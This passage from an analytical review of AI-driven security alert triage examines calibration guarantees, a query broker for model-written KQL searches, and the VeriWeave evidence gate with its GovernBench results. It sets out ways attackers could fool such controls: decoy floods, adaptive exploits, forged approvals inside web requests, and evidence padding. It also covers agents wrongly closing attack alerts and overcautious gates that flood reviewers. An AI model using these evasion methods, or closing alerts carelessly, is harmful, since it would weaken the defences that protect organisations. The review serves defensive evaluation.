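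In a SOC, an attacker could deliberately cause such a change by flooding analysts with decoys. As analysts mark the decoys harmless, the measured attack rate falls, and the same correction would then lower every alert's score. If it cut the odds tenfold, an alert with a 5% chance of being an attack would drop to about 0.5%. The lower scores would be right if the decoys were spread evenly across all kinds of alert, but an attacker would have no reason to do that.

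In each run, the audit also divided the patients into three groups, using one to fit the correction, another to set the threshold and the last to measure the results. A SOC could do the same, but it would need to divide its data by intrusion. If alerts from the same intrusion appeared in more than one group, the results would look too good.

### How an attacker breaks the guarantee

Alerts can stop being exchangeable even without an attacker, because networks change. Li tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The method was no less safe, with wrong labels at or below 1.1% in all eight tests, but it became less useful, as the share of alerts labelled correctly ranged from 100% down to 4%.

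Li did not run the harder test of an attacker who studies the system. Suppose an intruder tries different versions of an exploit until the model confidently labels one as scanning. That version's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, because the intruder chose it for being near the top. The system could then mislabel it every time, whatever error rate the calibration was meant to guarantee.

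The overall error rate might not reveal this. If the intruder sends 20 of these exploits among 980 simple scans, and the system mislabels every exploit but no scans, only 2% of the labels are wrong. The SOC would still be well within a 5% error target.

Li suggests methods that update the calibration as traffic changes. These methods would help against gradual change, but they need correct labels for recent alerts, and an attacker can switch to another version before those labels arrive.

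### Checking a model's queries before they run

De La Cruz and colleagues' framework limits how a model gathers evidence using searches written in Kusto Query Language (KQL), which Microsoft's security products use. These searches only read data, but a bad one can still expose private information, run up large costs or mislead the analyst.

An analyst describes what to look for, and the model drafts a plan. The framework fits the plan to a query template that engineers have already approved. A piece of software called the broker then checks the query:

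- Does the analyst have permission to read these tables?
- Does the query have a time range and a maximum number of rows?
- Does it reveal sensitive fields?
- Is it within the cost limit?
- Does a person need to approve it?

The broker can approve the query, change it, reject it or refer it to a person. A read-only account runs the approved query, and the framework records every step.

De La Cruz and colleagues describe how to evaluate the framework but report no measurements. Testing would begin with synthetic data, then move to past incidents, simulated attacks, a supervised pilot and limited live use. To pass the first stage, at least 95% of the model's queries must match the real structure of the data, every query must have a time limit, and the broker must block every unsafe request that the testers plant. Later stages would compare the broker with a fixed query library, an AI model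 that has no broker, and analysts who write their own queries. The researchers also plan to remove one control at a time to see what each contributes.

Passing the first stage of testing would justify a pilot, but it would not show that the framework improves a SOC's work.

Blocking every planted request is limited evidence that a broker works. A broker that blocks 100 out of 100 could still let through up to 3% of similar requests, at 95% confidence, and testers can plant only the requests they think of. A broker that rejects every query would also pass. De La Cruz and colleagues recognise that a broker has little value if it blocks too much legitimate work, so the share of legitimate queries it blocks should count as much as the share of unsafe queries it blocks.

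Search limits could hide an attack during triage. The 3CX malware waited a week before contacting the attackers, so a search of the past 24 hours would have found that contact but not the update that caused it. An attacker could also create thousands of matching records to push the important one past the row limit. The agents in ALERT-BENCH often closed attack alerts after a search found nothing, and they might treat shortened results the same way. The broker should therefore notify the model whenever a limit has cut off results. Testers could check this by planting attacks whose evidence lies just outside the limits.

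The broker also has no control over the model's conclusion. A triage agent could run only approved queries and still wrongly close the alert.

### An evidence gate for enterprise agents

VeriWeave checks what an agent wants to do. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues designed it for agents that carry out company tasks such as installing software or sending data to a partner, and they did not test it on SOC alerts. The agent submits a proposed action with supporting evidence, and a fixed program gives one of three answers:

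- **Deny**, if any rule prohibits the action.
- **Review** by a person, if a rule requires it, if necessary evidence is missing or if no rule covers the action.
- **Allow**, in all other cases.

The evidence must be of the right type. If a rule requires an approved change record, other documents cannot replace it, however many there are. VeriWeave also scores each item on features such as its source, its signature and whether it is current, and rejects items that score too low.

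The researchers built a benchmark called GovernBench to test the gate. It has 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including healthcare and finance, and some contain manipulated evidence or requests. The last column lists suggestions for similar tests for alert triage, which GovernBench does not include.

| Manipulation | VeriWeave's defence | Possible test for triage |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date evidence | checks that evidence is current | an approval for work that ended last month |
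| Forged signature | checks the signature | a fake change ticket |
| Official-sounding text in a weak source | considers the source's authority | a false approval inside a web request |
| Too much evidence | requires particular types | hundreds of harmless log entries around a malicious one |
| Contradictory evidence | sends the case for review | an approval that names a different machine |
| Old version of a policy | checks the version | a closure rule that the SOC has withdrawn |
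| A different tool for the same action | checks the context and reviews unknown actions | a renamed attack program |

VeriWeave gave the expected answer in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent for review. A conventional system that grants permission according to a person's role made that mistake in 50.5% of cases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues then removed VeriWeave's controls one at a time.

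| Control removed | Unsafe actions allowed, share of all cases | Manipulated cases that got an unsafe action allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence requirements | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Priority for prohibitions | 21.2% | 0% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Required human review | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the correct policy version | 6.7% | 0% |
| Check for contradictions | 0.1% | 0.7% |

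The full system still erred in 1.1% of cases, probably by requiring unnecessary reviews. Without the evidence requirements, every error was an unsafe action that the system allowed, so the full system's errors seem to come from the gate rejecting good evidence.

### When the benchmark and the gate share assumptions

GovernBench's answer key follows the same principles as VeriWeave, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the 98.9% hard to interpret. If the designers forgot a type of manipulation when they built the gate, they probably left it out of the benchmark too. The conventional system did badly partly because it cannot request evidence or a review, which many of the cases require.

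The results for removed controls also depend on the benchmark's mix of cases, and a SOC could face a very different mix. Removing the contradiction check made almost no difference, but this may only mean that few cases depended on it.

The benchmark also assumes that attackers have not taken over the signing keys or the trusted sources of evidence. It tests forged signatures but not genuine signatures on malicious material, such as the 3CX app.

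A second test compared answers from VeriWeave and Gemma 4 31B, a language model, with those of two human annotators. The annotators judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, without seeing each other's answers or any system's. They agreed on all 150, allowing 80 actions, denying 50 and sending 20 for review.

| | VeriWeave | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the annotators | 80% | 97.3% |
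| Unsafe actions allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Allowable actions sent for review | 30 | 1 |
| Prohibited actions sent for review | 0 | 3 |

The paper reports a false-review rate of 2.7% for Gemma, but that figure counts all four of Gemma's errors. Under the paper's definition, only the one error involving an allowable action counts, which makes the rate 0.7%. VeriWeave's rate is 20%.

VeriWeave's 30 errors reveal the most about shared assumptions. The developers had written provisional answers before the annotators began, and had marked the same 30 cases for review. VeriWeave therefore appears to have matched the developers' answers on all 150 cases, although its accuracy against the annotators' answers was 80%.

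The annotators found no unsafe permissions. But only 70 of the cases called for a denial or a review, so either system could still allow up to about 4% of similar actions. The test is too small to show which system is safer. The annotators agreed on every case, which suggests that the cases were clearer than many security alerts.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues prefer a fixed program because it gives the same answer every time and records why. These are advantages in an investigation, even though Gemma had higher agreement. But a fixed rule that is too cautious will be too cautious every time, which creates extra work for the reviewers.

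### What a small demonstration can show

Many systems have been tested much less than VeriWeave. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes three small prototypes to illustrate that AI agents can do security work. A demonstration like this can show that a system's parts work together, but it usually has too few cases to measure errors.

Suppose a demonstration gives a triage agent six alerts, all from attacks, and the agent escalates every one. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. If only three of the six came from attacks, the limit would be 63%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require the agent to escalate about 300 attack alerts, from many different intrusions, without a miss.

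However, more cases do not always provide better evidence. GovernBench has 60,000 cases, 10,000 times as many as a six-alert demonstration, but they did not reveal a problem that the 150 cases with outside answers did. Six difficult alerts chosen by an independent team could be more informative than thousands that the developers generated.

### Planting attacks to test the reviewers

Most governance methods send doubtful cases to a person on the assumption that the person will decide correctly. A SOC can test this assumption by planting known attacks, a practice called seeding. Bono's trial did this by giving analysts malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared. A working SOC could replay recorded attacks or have authorised testers carry out new ones.

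Seeded attacks measure the whole path from the alert to the analyst's decision. On the earlier day with 5,000 decoys, triage escalated 95% of the attack alerts, but analysts had time to read only about 34% of their queue. If they recognised 80% of the attack alerts they read, they would identify

0.95 × 0.34 × 0.80,

or about 26% of the total. A SOC that planted 50 attack alerts would expect its analysts to find 13. That result would have a wide margin of error, from about 15% to 40%, but it would be more than enough to show that a triage recall of 95% was giving the wrong impression.

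The design of the test affects what it measures:

- Seeded alerts should look like ordinary ones and arrive by the same route, or analysts will learn to spot them.
- Some should carry a wrong verdict from the AI system, to measure how often analysts accept it.
- Some should go into the sample of closed alerts that analysts check, to measure how often the checkers repeat the system's mistakes.
- A few people need to know which alerts are planted, so that they can stop a response before it disrupts real work.

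Seeding takes analysts' time away from real alerts. In the example, they would read about 16 of the 50 planted alerts, which would take four hours at 15 minutes each. Seeding also measures performance only on attacks that the testers know how to imitate.

### Testing with a limited number of reviewers

A method can pass every test of its decisions and still fail because too few people are available. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that the people overseeing AI agents can become overloaded before anyone can intervene. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues add that overloaded teams may bypass a gate or approve cases mechanically, and recommend tracking unnecessary reviews, waiting time and each reviewer's workload.

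In the reported results, the annotators marked 20 of the 150 cases for human review, and VeriWeave marked 50. A company with enough reviewers to meet the annotators' standard would need two and a half times as many to meet VeriWeave's.

The effect could be worse in a SOC. If an evidence gate unnecessarily sent an extra 20% of 10,000 daily alerts for review, analysts would receive 2,000 more alerts but have time to review only 520 in total. The 20% comes from invented company tasks and doesn't predict the rate for security alerts, but a much lower rate would still fill the queue.

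VeriWeave sends any action it does not recognise to a person. A triage system with the same rule would escalate every unfamiliar alert, and an attacker could exploit this because unfamiliar activity is easy to invent. GovernBench would count each of those escalations as a correct decision. The researchers tested the software under heavy traffic, and it processed all 40,040 requests without a failure, but they did not run an equivalent test on the human reviewers.

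A test of escalation under load would plant the same attacks on a normal day, on a day with twice as many alerts and during a flood of decoy alerts. It would record how many attacks the analysts found each time, how long they took and what happened to the cases they did not reach. Those unreviewed cases are easy to overlook, but if they close automatically at the end of a shift, escalating them to a person has only delayed their closure.

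### What official guidance and law require

NIST, the US standards agency, published its current incident-response guidance in 2025. De La Cruz and colleagues say it emphasises preparation, analysis, communication, recovery and continuous improvement, rather than detection tools alone. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers both using AI in defence and protecting AI systems. Both documents describe what an organisation should achieve, but neither sets a maximum share of attacks that triage may miss.

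The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have human oversight, keep records and be suitably accurate and robust. Its oversight rules mention automation bias. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report that, following an amendment in July 2026, these duties apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

These duties probably do not cover a tool that only triages security alerts. The closest entry in the list covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. Under Recital 55 of the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides how courts read a law but is not binding, and the answer depends on all the tool's intended uses. For example, a product that also evaluated employees' behaviour at work could be high-risk under a different entry.

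Following a rule does not ensure better escalation, even where the rule applies. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues make a similar distinction about their system, which enforces the policies a company has chosen but does not determine whether the company is obeying the law. They also checked whether their legal test cases cited the right sources and dates. They found no errors, but this check could not show whether any of the decisions were good.

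Suppose a company's policy requires a person to approve every alert closure. On the example day, triage closes 9,482 alerts. A proper 15-minute review of each would take about 2,370 hours, while approving each after a ten-second glance would take about 26. The company's records would show full compliance either way. To find out whether the policy helps, the company could plant the same mix of attacks before and after introducing it, and count how many the analysts identify in time to respond.
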